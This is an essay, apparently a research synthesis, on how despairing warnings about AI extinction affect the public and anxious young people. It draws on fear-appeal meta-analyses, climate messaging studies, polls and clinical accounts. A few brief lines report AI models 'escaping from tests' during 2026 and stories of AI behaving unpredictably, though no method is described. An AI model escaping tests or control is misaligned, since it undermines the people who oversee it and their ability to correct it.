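The threat determines how strongly people react, and efficacy determines whether they deal with the danger or only with the fear. Witte's "critical point" is where the threat begins to outweigh efficacy. People who think nothing can work reach it immediately, while those who are confident in the remedy never reach it, however frightening the message.

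A claim that extinction is nearly certain makes the threat about as high as it can be. If the speaker adds that nobody can stop it, response efficacy falls to almost nothing, and Witte would expect listeners to change the subject or turn against the speaker. A conditional claim, such as "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", is just as frightening but leaves a remedy. Listeners may doubt that governments would agree to a treaty, and they can't sign one themselves, so their efficacy may be low but not zero.

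Reassurance can also fail to address people's concerns. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, several European governments told citizens that their countries' reactors were safe. In a poll of people living near two French nuclear sites, only 11 percent wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40 percent wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened, and 43 percent wanted to know about accident prevention and the effects of radiation.

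### What frightening messages do on average

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in 248 separate samples. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none at all, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the two groups differed by 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29, 95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). With a difference of that size, the average person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to its advice than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

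Frightening messages had a larger effect when they included an efficacy statement (d = 0.43) than when they did not (d = 0.21). Because the effect was positive even without one, Tannenbaum and colleagues rejected the view that fear without a remedy backfires. They found no type of message, recommended behaviour or audience for which frightening messages did harm on average.

Some experiments presented the same threat both with a remedy that sounded effective and with either a weak-sounding remedy or no mention of one. Four of these experiments show how much the results can vary.

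| Subject | People in each comparison | Effect of more fear, remedy weak or missing (d) | Effect of more fear, remedy effective (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulimia | 22 | −0.60 | 1.40 |
| HIV | 30 | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| Smoking | about 277 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Exercise | 40 | 1.42 | 1.22 |

The first three fit Witte's model, since a scarier message had no effect unless people also heard that they could do something. The negative results for bulimia and HIV are small and come from so few people that they could be due to chance. The exercise experiment doesn't fit the model, because fear worked at least as well without any mention of a remedy.

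Adding fear to a message that was already moderately frightening made no clear difference. In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, the effect was d = −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. If that holds for AI, an advocate who presents a 10 percent risk as near-certain may frighten people more without persuading them more, though the interval is too wide to be sure.

Only 71 of the 248 samples behind these averages measured how afraid people felt, so anger or disgust may have caused some of the effect. Most experiments also measured what people thought or intended rather than what they did. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that fear made no difference.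 Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the 2015 analysis, advised against using fear alone and thought that training people in the skills they need would usually work better, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015).

### When the message says the remedy fails

Tannenbaum and colleagues didn't separate messages that leave out a remedy from messages that say there is none, which are closer to despair. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) did separate them in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, a second analysis that covered 19,736 people in 158 comparisons and looked only at intentions and behaviour. It reused many of the same experiments, so it doesn't independently confirm the first analysis.

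In 17 of the comparisons, the frightening message cast doubt on its own remedy. These messages had an effect of d = 0.23, against 0.18 for messages that didn't mention whether the remedy worked. After adjusting for other differences between the messages, Bigsby and Albarracín couldn't tell whether doubt helped or hurt. Eight comparisons used messages that suggested the remedy was both weak and hard to carry out. Those seemed to do somewhat worse than messages without such discouragement, but the difference could have been due to chance. There are few such experiments, probably because researchers think it unethical to lower people's confidence that they can protect themselves.

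This is the closest the research on fear comes to testing despair, and it isn't very close. One of the discouraging messages told people, accurately, that they could still catch HIV while using a condom. Condoms are well worth using despite that risk, and nobody told participants that they would die whatever they did.

The evidence is much stronger for offering a remedy along with the frightening message. In 19 comparisons that varied information about the remedy within the same experiment, frightening messages with a remedy worked better than those with no remedy or a doubtful one (d = 0.79). That difference is more than twice the average effect of fear. Telling people that the remedy works was enough, and telling them that they could carry it out added little. This helps advocates of a treaty modestly, because it is easier to argue that a treaty would work than to persuade one listener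 that he or she could bring it about.

But four-fifths of these messages concerned health. Environmental threats are more like the threat from AI, because no individual can remove the danger alone. In the 11 comparisons about the environment, the effect of fear was only d = 0.06.

### Gloom in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, including a "doom and gloom" text about its consequences. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the 11 or to a control group that read a passage of literature. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about it on social media. Finally, participants could do up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out combinations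 of digits, and the researchers paid to have a real tree planted for each page completed.

The gloomy text raised willingness to share a fact about climate change by 12.1 percent, more than any other intervention tested. But it reduced the number of trees planted, had little effect on average support for climate policy, and lowered that support among people who already doubted climate change. The fact to be shared was that eating no meat or dairy at two out of three meals could cut food emissions by 60 percent, and greater willingness to pass on such practical advice is not a sign of giving up.

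In a passage that Resilience quoted, two of the researchers, Madalina Vlasceanu and Jay Van Bavel, later wrote that such messages can "induce helplessness" as well as motivate people to spread the word. They didn't measure helplessness, though, and the fall in tree planting has another possible explanation. The messages that reduced it also took the longest to get through, so people may have lost patience with the online survey. Some of the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for time. But three other messages also reduced planting, and one of these invited people to work together, so gloom can't be the whole reason.

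The other effects were small. The message that most increased policy support, by 2.6 points out of 100, asked people to write a letter to a child who would read it in the future. Receiving a letter seems to do less than writing one. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested letters from an imagined future person, or from the reader's own future child, on 1,654 parents. Neither kind increased support for climate policy or gifts to a tree-planting charity, compared with a factual report. This gives reason to doubt that a story about a daughter's first lost tooth would move parents more than plain facts would.

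*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none raised donations. A single message, hopeful or not, rarely changes what people do when the action requires a sacrifice.

### Hopeful and hopeless endings

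Some experiments have tested something closer to despair by describing the same danger with either a hopeful or a hopeless ending. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) argued that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is fair and orderly, and that some people protect that belief by denying the danger. In the first of two experiments, 97 Berkeley students read a text about global warming that ended with either possible solutions or devastation. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the hopeful ending reduced scepticism about climate change and the hopeless one increased it. Students with a weak belief in a just world didn't show this pattern.

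Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, in which 45 people from 15 American cities unscrambled sentences. Some were given sentences meant to make them think of the world as fair, and those people became more sceptical about global warming after watching a frightening video. Feinberg and Willer recommended less apocalyptic messages that present solutions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*.

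The 2011 finding is often cited, but it rests on 142 participants, and the two researchers behind it came to doubt it. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), they called the original experiments underpowered and proposed repeating them with 6,860 people. Both also worked on the 2026 study by Voelkel and colleagues, which included five attempts to replicate three highly cited climate strategies and found only limited evidence that the strategies persuade anyone. The 2011 finding is best treated as a plausible idea that still needs a proper test.

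Brandi Morris and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in 2020, when they compared optimistic and pessimistic endings to climate appeals. The pessimistic endings stirred more emotion and made people think the risk was greater. In some of their studies, they also strengthened people's belief that their own actions would matter. Perhaps a happy ending lets listeners relax because someone else seems to be handling the problem. But a pessimistic ending is milder than a claim that it is too late, and people who believe more strongly that their actions matter may still not act.

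Surveys have linked fatalism to less willingness to act. Adam Mayer and Keith Smith reported in 2019 that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less willing to change their habits or pay to prevent it. The belief may discourage them, or people who don't want to pay may find it convenient to think that paying is pointless. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

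### What researchers have tested on AI

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared 89 audience members' estimates, before and after the event, of how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50 to about 70 percent, and the mean from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

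Most people (54) kept the same estimate, while 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs. Of the 15 who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The share who agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93 percent before the event to 96 percent afterwards, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent.

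This is decent evidence that a blunt warning doesn't put off people who chose to come and hear one, but weak evidence about anyone else. There was no control group, only about half of the roughly 180 people present answered both surveys, and some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask whether people felt hopeful or helpless, or whether they did anything afterwards.

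Reading seems to move experts even less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading short pieces on AI safety, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

No experiment on AI appears to have separated despair from fear. One that did would give everybody a text of the same length, so that tiredness couldn't explain the results, and would vary three things:

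- The odds of extinction, at 10 or 99 percent.
- The remedy, with the text arguing either that a treaty could still prevent extinction or that nothing will come in time.
- The tone, either plain or in mourning language.

This makes eight versions. Researchers would first measure fear, hope and efficacy, then support for a treaty, and then whether people give time or money, for example by writing to a legislator or donating part of their payment. They would ask again a month later, because a text that shocks people into writing one letter might also wear them out. They would need about 4(2.8/d)² people in total for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size d from any one of the three factors. For d = 0.1, which is realistic given the climate results, that is about 3,100 people. Testing whether hopelessness cancels the effect of high odds would take roughly four times as many, or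 12,500, which is still fewer than Voelkel and colleagues recruited.

The study would have to tell some participants that their situation is hopeless, an ethical problem that has kept such experiments rare. Researchers could reduce the problem by using statements that advocates have already published, and by telling all participants afterwards about the efforts to prevent a disaster and the experts who consider one much less likely.

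Until somebody runs that study, the climate results are the best substitute, but they may not transfer well. One person can reduce climate change slightly by planting a tree, but can't prevent a small part of human extinction. Most people in the 63-country study also already believed in climate change, with an average belief of 85.7 out of 100. The gloomy text lowered policy support among those who were unsure, and far more people may be unsure about extinction from AI. Many of the best-known warnings about AI also come from people who build it, whereas climate scientists don't run oil companies, and this difference may affect how much listeners trust the warnings.

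### Belief without action

Many people tell pollsters that they believe the warnings. In an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov poll, about half of US adults thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Even more may agree that the risk deserves attention. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey.

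The half of American adults who thought AI was likely to destroy humanity number well over 100 million. By May 2026, about a thousand people had pledged to join Yudkowsky and Soares's march, fewer than one for every 100,000 Americans who held that belief. The comparison is unfair, since most of them will never have heard of the pledge, and they may have acted in other ways nobody has counted. But a danger to everyone's life would normally draw larger crowds.

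Despair is one explanation for the gap between belief and action. People who are sure that AI will kill them and that nothing can stop it have no reason to march. But climate change shows a similar gap among people who mostly hadn't read anything gloomy. People do less as the effort required rises, whether or not they despair. In the 63-country study, average support for climate policies was 72.2 out of 100, well below average belief. About 57 percent of people were willing to share a fact, and half finished all eight pages of the tree task.

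People may also not mean quite what they tell pollsters. In *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*, Hannah Ritchie, who writes about climate data, discusses a survey in which many young people agreed that humanity is "doomed". She warns that people understand the word differently and often answer quickly without thinking it through. An American who says that AI will probably destroy humanity but still plans a kitchen extension has probably never had to treat his answer as a forecast, though he may be in denial.

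### Does doom talk serve inaction?

Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that despair leads people to give up. In 2017 he and two co-authors wrote in The Washington Post that doomsday scenarios do as much harm as climate denial. In his book *The New Climate War* (2021), he argued that people who think it is too late end up doing as little as people who think nothing is wrong, which benefits fossil fuel companies. Ritchie similarly calls telling children they will die from climate change "wrong and ineffective".

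Experiments give limited support to the view that despair makes people give up. Frightening messages work better when they offer a remedy, so an advocate who denies that one exists probably loses most of the effect. The fall in tree planting also fits Mann's view, though tiredness may explain much of it. But frightening messages don't backfire on average, and the gloomy climate text got more people to speak up. Ritchie's own case fits her argument poorly, since she says she felt helpless about the climate for years, yet she became one of the best-known writers on the subject. Yudkowsky's despair spurred some people on and discouraged others.

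Mann's argument applies to AI only when an advocate says it is too late to stop superintelligence. An AI company would benefit if the public believed that, much as an oil company benefits if people think the climate is already lost. The AI company gains nothing if people expect to die unless governments shut down its projects. Yudkowsky's claim that extinction is nearly certain leads to a demand for a treaty as long as he says that governments could still prevent it, but the claim risks serving the companies if he or his readers leave that out.

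Soares and his colleagues at MIRI claim the opposite, that only the full truth will move people far enough. The Harvard event shows that a frank warning can raise people's estimates of the risk, but Kestin and Soares didn't compare it with a softer one, so they can't show that a softer one would have failed. The 2023 poll suggests that a softer warning can at least win agreement, since seven in ten voters endorsed a mild one-sentence statement. But agreeing with the statement didn't commit them to anything, and MIRI may be right that people won't accept drastic measures without hearing how bad the danger is. Nobody has tested that, and the climate studies suggest that one message, however honest, won't be enough.

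In *Down with AI doom*, Kate Devlin (2026), a professor of AI and society at King's College London, objects to a different claim of inevitability, that everyone must get on board with AI or be left behind. She argues that such talk hides the choices that people and companies are making. In a survey by her institute, 70 percent of respondents thought they would find it difficult or impossible to avoid AI. Devlin is writing about chatbots in offices and phones and never mentions extinction, but people who warn of extinction can make the same mistake. Someone who says "AI will kill us all" describes a decision that particular companies make every day as if no one controlled it.

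Powerlessness doesn't always make people passive. Devlin thinks it is feeding resentment of the big technology companies, and points to lawsuits over copyright, tens of thousands of letters to members of parliament about private data, and marches against data centres. These people have a specific grievance and someone who could put it right, such as a court or a planning committee, so their efficacy is much higher than that of people who fear extinction. Witte might still say that the marchers are only controlling their fear, since she classed angry protests by the neighbours of a nuclear reactor that way. That makes sense for skin cancer, which protest can't prevent, but much less for a data centre, because enough protest can stop the company from building it.

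## What does this language do to anxious and young listeners?

Experiments on frightening messages rarely measure how people slept afterwards. Nobody has counted the people who suffer serious distress because they expect AI to cause human extinction. Pollsters have measured how many people believe it will, psychiatrists have started to write about "AI anxiety" in general, and therapists have described what their clients bring up. Older research on young people's fear of climate change and nuclear war fills some of the gap.

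### Believing it and being troubled by it

Many people say that AI may end humanity without seeming very upset about it. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, calculated that a quarter of voters held the belief but left AI off their list, so only about one believer in fourteen put it in the top two. Some of the others may be frightened but think politicians can't help, so leaving AI off the list doesn't prove that they are calm.

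Poll results depend a good deal on the wording of the question. When YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that some technology would end the human race, 41 percent said yes, but only 14 percent were very concerned. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) came out eight days after Coxon's thread. The difference between that 63 percent and the 27 percent in early summer can't simply be credited to Coxon, because one poll reported what people feared AI could do and the other what they thought likely.

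SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes someone who reads that AI may kill everyone and, within the hour, asks a chatbot to draft an email. The blog cites the October 2025 poll in which about half of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity and 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People can hold a belief like this for years without being distressed by it. Surveys of belief therefore give, at best, an upper limit on how many people are distressed, and the true number is probably much lower.

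### Fear for jobs under the same name

The phrase "AI anxiety" covers several fears that have little in common. Jo (2026), a psychiatrist in South Korea, separates five in the review *Artificial intelligence anxiety*: not keeping up with the technology, losing one's job or role, being watched or judged by systems nobody can explain, losing a sense of what is special about humans, and catastrophe. Jo stresses that AI anxiety isn't a psychiatric diagnosis and that there is limited evidence it causes psychiatric symptoms. The main questionnaire on it has four parts, on learning, job loss, AI's social blind spots, and humanlike machines. None covers extinction, so a high score is almost no indication of whether someone expects to die because of AI.

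Most figures on young people's worries about AI concern its everyday effects rather than extinction. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 55 percent of American adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the first majority in that age group. This was 24 points higher than in 2021, according to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026). In Talev's *Youth poll* (2026), 27 percent of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, yet 71 percent were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. In the Australian part of a survey covered by Times Higher Education's *AI ‘double-edged sword’ increases anxiety among students*, 52 percent of students put being falsely accused of cheating among their top three fears about AI.

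The most alarming figure on existential fear, and the least reliable, comes from a Saudi survey of 300 people. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) reported that 96 percent had a fear of death linked to AI. The researchers took a general questionnaire about death, guilt and meaning and added a few words about recent AI development before each statement, such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." Nobody answered the same statements without the added words, so the survey can't show whether AI affected the answers. Of the 300 people, 143 said they weren't aware of recent developments such as ChatGPT. Only 53 agreed that they knew life had meaning, which is hard to believe and suggests that many people misread the statements or that the answers were recorded incorrectly.

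### What therapists and doctors hear

*'I think I have AI anxiety'* (Blashki, 2026) is a Melbourne family doctor's account from February. A patient told him, half smiling, that AI was making them anxious, which he took as persistent unease rather than a clinical disorder. He wrote that most people don't fear an AI apocalypse from day to day, but that the fear surfaces when there are news stories about AI behaving unpredictably. His example was a social network for AI agents, and by the autumn there were far more serious stories.

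Therapists sounded more worried in the weeks after Coxon left Anthropic. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026), written for The Week, collected several of their accounts. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that clients' fears about AI were now a regular part of her workday and that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. Her clients outside the technology industry had the same fears. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, called the feeling "techistential dread", though he defined it as not knowing whether the next advance will help or hurt.

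"Existential" is ambiguous here. Psychologists often use it to mean questions about the purpose of one's own life. Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness* reports that Elaine Ryan, a psychologist in Ireland, keeps hearing people ask "Where do I fit now?" In Scientific American's *‘AI Anxiety’ Is on the Rise*, a psychologist named Alvord lists her clients' worries as privacy, jobs, cheating and the possibility that humans become obsolete. A person who fears being useless and a person who fears that their children will be killed may both say they have existential dread about AI, but they need quite different help.

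These reports are good evidence that some people, not only programmers, are bringing fear of AI to therapy. None of them gives figures, separates fear of extinction from other fears, or compares clients with people who have never seen a therapist. It is also hard to generalise from Silicon Valley, since its residents have more reason than most people to think about AI.

### What students and teenagers say about extinction

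In a 2024 poll of about a thousand American teenagers aged 13 to 18, 47 percent were concerned about advanced AI escaping human control, TIME reported. More were concerned about misinformation (59 percent) and deepfakes (58 percent). Losing control of AI isn't the same as extinction, and the poll didn't measure how strongly the teenagers felt.

In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), about 40 percent of students agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. But when students named their biggest concerns in their own words, only nine of the 134 answers in the published table were about extinction, while 44 were about job loss. These answers are probably a better guide to what was on students' minds, because people readily agree with frightening statements that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. The survey is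 more than two years old, though, and came before the warnings and escapes of 2026.

Hirabayashi and colleagues also found that students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree with the statement on extinction. They recommended that Harvard offer support groups and prepare for possible mental health crises caused by automation, loss of meaning or AI catastrophes. The advice was sensible, but they hadn't measured anyone's mental health.

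The highest estimates come from the Colorado School of Mines, a small engineering university. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (Ovi, Fierro and Smith, 2025) reports a September 2024 survey in which 664 students gave their own p(doom), on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46.7 percent, but few answers were near it, because most clustered around either 21 or 61 percent. Students from better-off families tended to give lower figures. Gender and field of study made no clear difference.

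Ovi and colleagues compared this with the 5 percent chance of extinction that AI researchers had given, but the two groups answered different questions. The students estimated the probability of "catastrophic outcomes (or 'doom')", with no time limit, and a student could have had mass unemployment in mind. The same students rated AI's current effects on society as about neutral and its effects on their own learning as mildly good. Despairing people would not usually answer this way, though nobody asked the students whether they were distressed.

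### The climate survey of 2021

The best-known comparison is a climate change survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, which Caroline Hickman of the University of Bath and colleagues published in *The Lancet Planetary Health*. VICE used the most quoted result as its headline, *56 Percent of Young People Think Humanity Is Doomed*. Seventy-five percent of respondents also found the future frightening, and 45 percent said that their feelings about climate change affected their daily lives and ability to function.

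The 45 percent figure matters most here because it is about harm rather than opinion. Hickman and colleagues counted people who said their feelings had a negative effect on at least one part of their lives, such as sleeping, concentrating, schoolwork or having fun. Someone who slept badly for one night after watching a documentary could truthfully have said yes. The study used no clinical interview or standard anxiety scale, so the figure doesn't mean that 45 percent were ill.

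The 56 percent figure has other problems. Respondents were given a list of gloomy statements, such as that the future is frightening, that humanity is doomed and that the things they value most will be destroyed, and asked whether climate change made them think each one. People who are unsure tend to agree with survey statements. The respondents came from an online panel, which leaves out young people who lack internet access or never volunteer for surveys. Avaaz, a campaigning organisation, paid for the work.

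In the Philippines, which typhoons hit every year, 92 percent of young people surveyed found the future frightening, compared with 56 percent in Finland. Some of that gap may come from national habits in answering surveys. But if campaigners were the main cause of young people's fear, one would expect the most fear where climate campaigns are loudest, and Finland has plenty of them. Living with floods and storms seems a more likely cause. Hickman called the anxiety "a completely rational reaction" to governments' failure to act. A rational fear can still make somebody ill, so this doesn't tell us how much treatment they need.

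### Children and the bomb

Psychiatrists had this argument earlier about nuclear war. Between 1978 and 1980, William Beardslee and John Mack surveyed more than a thousand American schoolchildren for a task force of the American Psychiatric Association. They asked what the word "nuclear" brought to mind and whether the threat had affected plans to marry or have children. Many children wrote that they doubted they would grow up. The results, published in 1982, got a great deal of attention from newspapers and Congress.

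Joseph Adelson, a psychologist, and Chester Finn, an education scholar, attacked this research in a 1985 article called "Terrorizing Children". They argued that the researchers opposed nuclear weapons, had chosen schools for convenience and had asked questions that invited frightened answers. Beardslee and Mack had themselves said the sample wasn't representative. The psychiatrist Robert Coles had long conversations with children in their homes and found that the frightened ones often had well-off parents who were active in the antinuclear movement, while working-class children seldom brought up the bomb. He suspected the children had picked up their fear from the adults.

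Better surveys addressed part of the criticism. John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor gave Californian teenagers a list of twenty worries without revealing which one they were studying. The teenagers ranked nuclear war near the top, though below the death of a parent. American high school seniors answered the same questions every year in a large national survey. The share who agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be "the fate of all mankind" within their lifetime rose from less than a quarter in 1976 to more than a third by 1982.

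So the fear was common and the researchers hadn't invented it, but it is much less certain that the fear made many children ill. The strongest evidence of harm came later, from Finland. Kari Poikolainen and colleagues questioned adolescents about nuclear war just before the Gulf War of 1991 and contacted them again five years later. Those who had often feared nuclear war were more likely to have common mental disorders as young adults. The fear may have contributed, or it may have been an early sign of an anxious temperament that would have led to these disorders anyway.

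| Young people | What they agreed with or feared | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US high school seniors, 1982 | Annihilation is probably mankind's fate in their lifetime | Over a third |
| 16 to 25s in ten countries, 2021 | Climate change makes them think humanity is doomed | 56% |
| US teenagers, 2024 | Concerned about AI escaping human control | 47% |
| Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | Extinction from AI should be a global priority | About 40% |

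The survey questions differ too much to rank the three fears. But in surveys forty years apart, a large minority of young people, and sometimes a majority, agreed with very dark statements about the future. Most of the high school seniors of 1982 went on to have jobs and families, so it would be wrong to assume that every young person who agrees with such a statement about AI has been harmed.

### Does the fear or the forecast come first?

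Distress and talk of doom often occur together, and there are at least three explanations. Despairing advocates may distress their listeners, already anxious people may seek out advocates who share their mood, or alarming events may upset everyone, including the advocates.

Most surveys can't show whether despairing language makes people anxious or anxious people seek it out. MarketingProfs reported that in late 2024, 36 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. The second group may have become concerned by reading about AI, or read about it because they were concerned. Suppose that a fifth of the public is anxious, and that 30 percent of anxious people and 10 percent of everyone else read despairing essays about AI. Then 43 percent of readers would be anxious, compared with 16 percent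 of non-readers, even if the essays had never upset anyone.

Research on violent news suggests that the first two explanations can both be true. Rebecca Thompson and colleagues followed more than 4,000 Americans for three years after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. People who saw more coverage of the bombing had more symptoms of stress, then worried more about future attacks, and watched more coverage of the Orlando nightclub shooting in 2016, which in turn predicted more stress. If warnings about AI work the same way, an anxious teenager who reads one essay is likely to read several more. But Thompson's team studied coverage of real deaths, and a forecast may well upset people less.

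Valentine, who wrote the essay about chilling out in 2028, gave the fullest version of the second explanation in "Here's the exit", a LessWrong post from November 2022. He wrote it for people whose thoughts about AI had taken over their lives. He argues that their bodies are reacting as though they must act within minutes, which is never true of AI, so something else must be causing the reaction. He thinks it is usually older pain that they can't bear to feel. In his account, thinking hard about the end of the world distracts them from that pain, much as drink distracts an alcoholic, and a community of people doing the same keeps giving them more to think about. He doesn't say that the danger is imaginary, but he advises them to stop for a while, put up with the withdrawal, and come back to AI later if it still seems important.

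One reader suspected Valentine of assuming that everyone's mind works like his own. This reader had spent their teens and twenties afraid of nuclear war and environmental collapse, and had decided that the underlying fear was of dying. That contradicts Valentine's account of the cause but fits his idea that one fear can move between disasters. In *the AI pandemic*, the psychiatrist Hsiung quotes a conference announcement that similarly claims whole societies have shifted their fear of annihilation from nuclear war to climate change to AI. Hsiung wonders whether the announcement is itself catastrophizing. The sequence could also have arisen because all three dangers are real and people noticed them in that order.

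Another reader had been terrified of death between the ages of 5 and 10, and coped by learning not to feel the fear. They thought this now made it too easy to waste time on things that wouldn't reduce the danger from AI. More calm might be wrong for somebody like that. A third complained that Valentine had left out the usual caveats on purpose. Valentine replied that people in that state can't take in a message full of qualifications. This may be true, but an advocate who wants to frighten people could defend a claim of near-certainty the same way.

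The theory is plausible for some people, though almost everyone can find some old pain if they look for it. It predicts that the people worst affected were anxious before they heard of AI. Researchers could check this by following young people for several years, as Poikolainen did.

The events of 2026 support the third explanation. Coxon's thread contained no mourning language, yet the therapists' accounts and the anxious messages to Tenbarge followed within weeks. Models had been escaping from tests all summer. Many people would still have been frightened if advocates had removed all the grief from their essays. Jo lists warnings from prominent experts, imagined scenarios, public debate and media stories as things that may strengthen the fear, but nobody has measured how much each adds.

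Politics also affects who becomes concerned. In 2023, 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI news, so the news alone can't explain why concern rose only among liberals.

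### Individual cases

One reader of "death with dignity" told the forum that the essay had "literally brought me to tears". They said that some people seemed to cope well with the idea of doom while others, including themselves, were badly hurt, and they asked for guidance on mental health. They also guessed that between 10 and 40 percent of AI safety researchers were suffering a good deal. That guess is unsupported, but the reader's account of crying at the essay is about as direct as evidence of its effect gets. A climate activist replied that severe depression had been one of the main threats to their movement until it began treating burnout as a practical problem.

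Some students have left university partly because of what they expect from AI. Alice Blair, who entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, told Forbes two years later that she had taken permanent leave because she was concerned she "might not be alive to graduate". She went to work for the Center for AI Safety. The same article described a Harvard student who had left to work on controlling AI. Both gave their own reasons, so there is little doubt that their expectations about AI mattered. But neither was resigned, and leaving for a job in the field is a deliberate risk rather than a breakdown. Students who leave with no job to go to are a greater worry, and reporters are unlikely to interview them.

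Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote in 2021 about a psychotic episode she had in 2017. She thought secrecy at work and talk of imminent catastrophe had contributed to it. Others who knew the people involved put more weight on a particular circle of friends and on drugs. Both sides were arguing from memory about an illness with many possible causes, and outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

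Violence is very rare, but it has happened. In April 2026, San Francisco police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man accused of throwing a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors said he was carrying writings about the threat of human extinction from AI. His lawyer said he was in a mental health crisis. If both were right, his beliefs about AI help explain why he chose that house, but not why he turned to violence when many others with the same beliefs have not.

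Reporters have also connected six deaths between 2022 and 2025 with the "Zizians", a small group of mostly young people who broke away from the rationalists. Several had first come to the San Francisco area because of the danger from AI. The killings that led to murder charges involved a landlord in a long dispute with some of the group and a border agent at a traffic stop. The group also had extreme views about animals and its own theory of the mind. Fear of AI is part of how its members met, but the charges don't establish that it caused any of the deaths.

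No court or coroner seems to have attributed a suicide to fear of extinction from AI. That is only slightly reassuring, because coroners seldom look into such reasons.

### Who is most at risk

The evidence is best for people who are already anxious. Jo says that a low tolerance of uncertainty and a habit of expecting the worst can reinforce catastrophic fears. A claim that everyone may die at some unknown date seems especially likely to trouble someone who has both. VICE spoke to Malika, a 15-year-old in Lebanon with an anxiety disorder, who felt that worrying about the climate had made her disorder worse.

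Heavy exposure comes next, mainly because of research on violent news. Jo adds isolation, and is particularly concerned about patients who talk to chatbots instead of other people. Chatbots are easy to reach at night, so even someone afraid of AI may turn to one for comfort. The link between isolation and fear of extinction specifically is a reasonable clinical guess that nobody has tested.

The effect of youth is harder to judge. In June, Pew Research Center found adults under 30 about as concerned about AI in general as people aged 65 and over. Jo reports especially high AI anxiety among people over 60, and the under-20s had the lowest scores in the Saudi survey, though that result may not mean much. Young people have more of their lives to lose and less experience of predicted disasters that never came. They are also choosing courses and careers, so a belief about the next ten years can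 change more of what they do. These are good reasons to take care with young listeners, but they don't show that this language harms them. There is hardly any evidence on children under 13, and Coles's visits suggest that researchers should begin by asking what the parents have been saying at home.

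## What do advocates owe anxious and young listeners?

In March 2023 the podcaster Lex Fridman interviewed Yudkowsky for more than three hours (*Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Lex Fridman Podcast). Near the end he asked for advice for people in high school and college. "Don't expect it to be a long life," Yudkowsky answered. He told them not to put their happiness into the future, which was probably not that long, and added that nobody knows the day or the hour. Fridman asked if there was anything they could fight for. Yudkowsky said that he meant to go down fighting but hardly knew how, and that it was painful to think about what to say to children. He was trying to be ready in case he was wrong in some hopeful way. He said a huge public outcry might help if it led governments to shut down the computers that train AI, but he didn't expect one.

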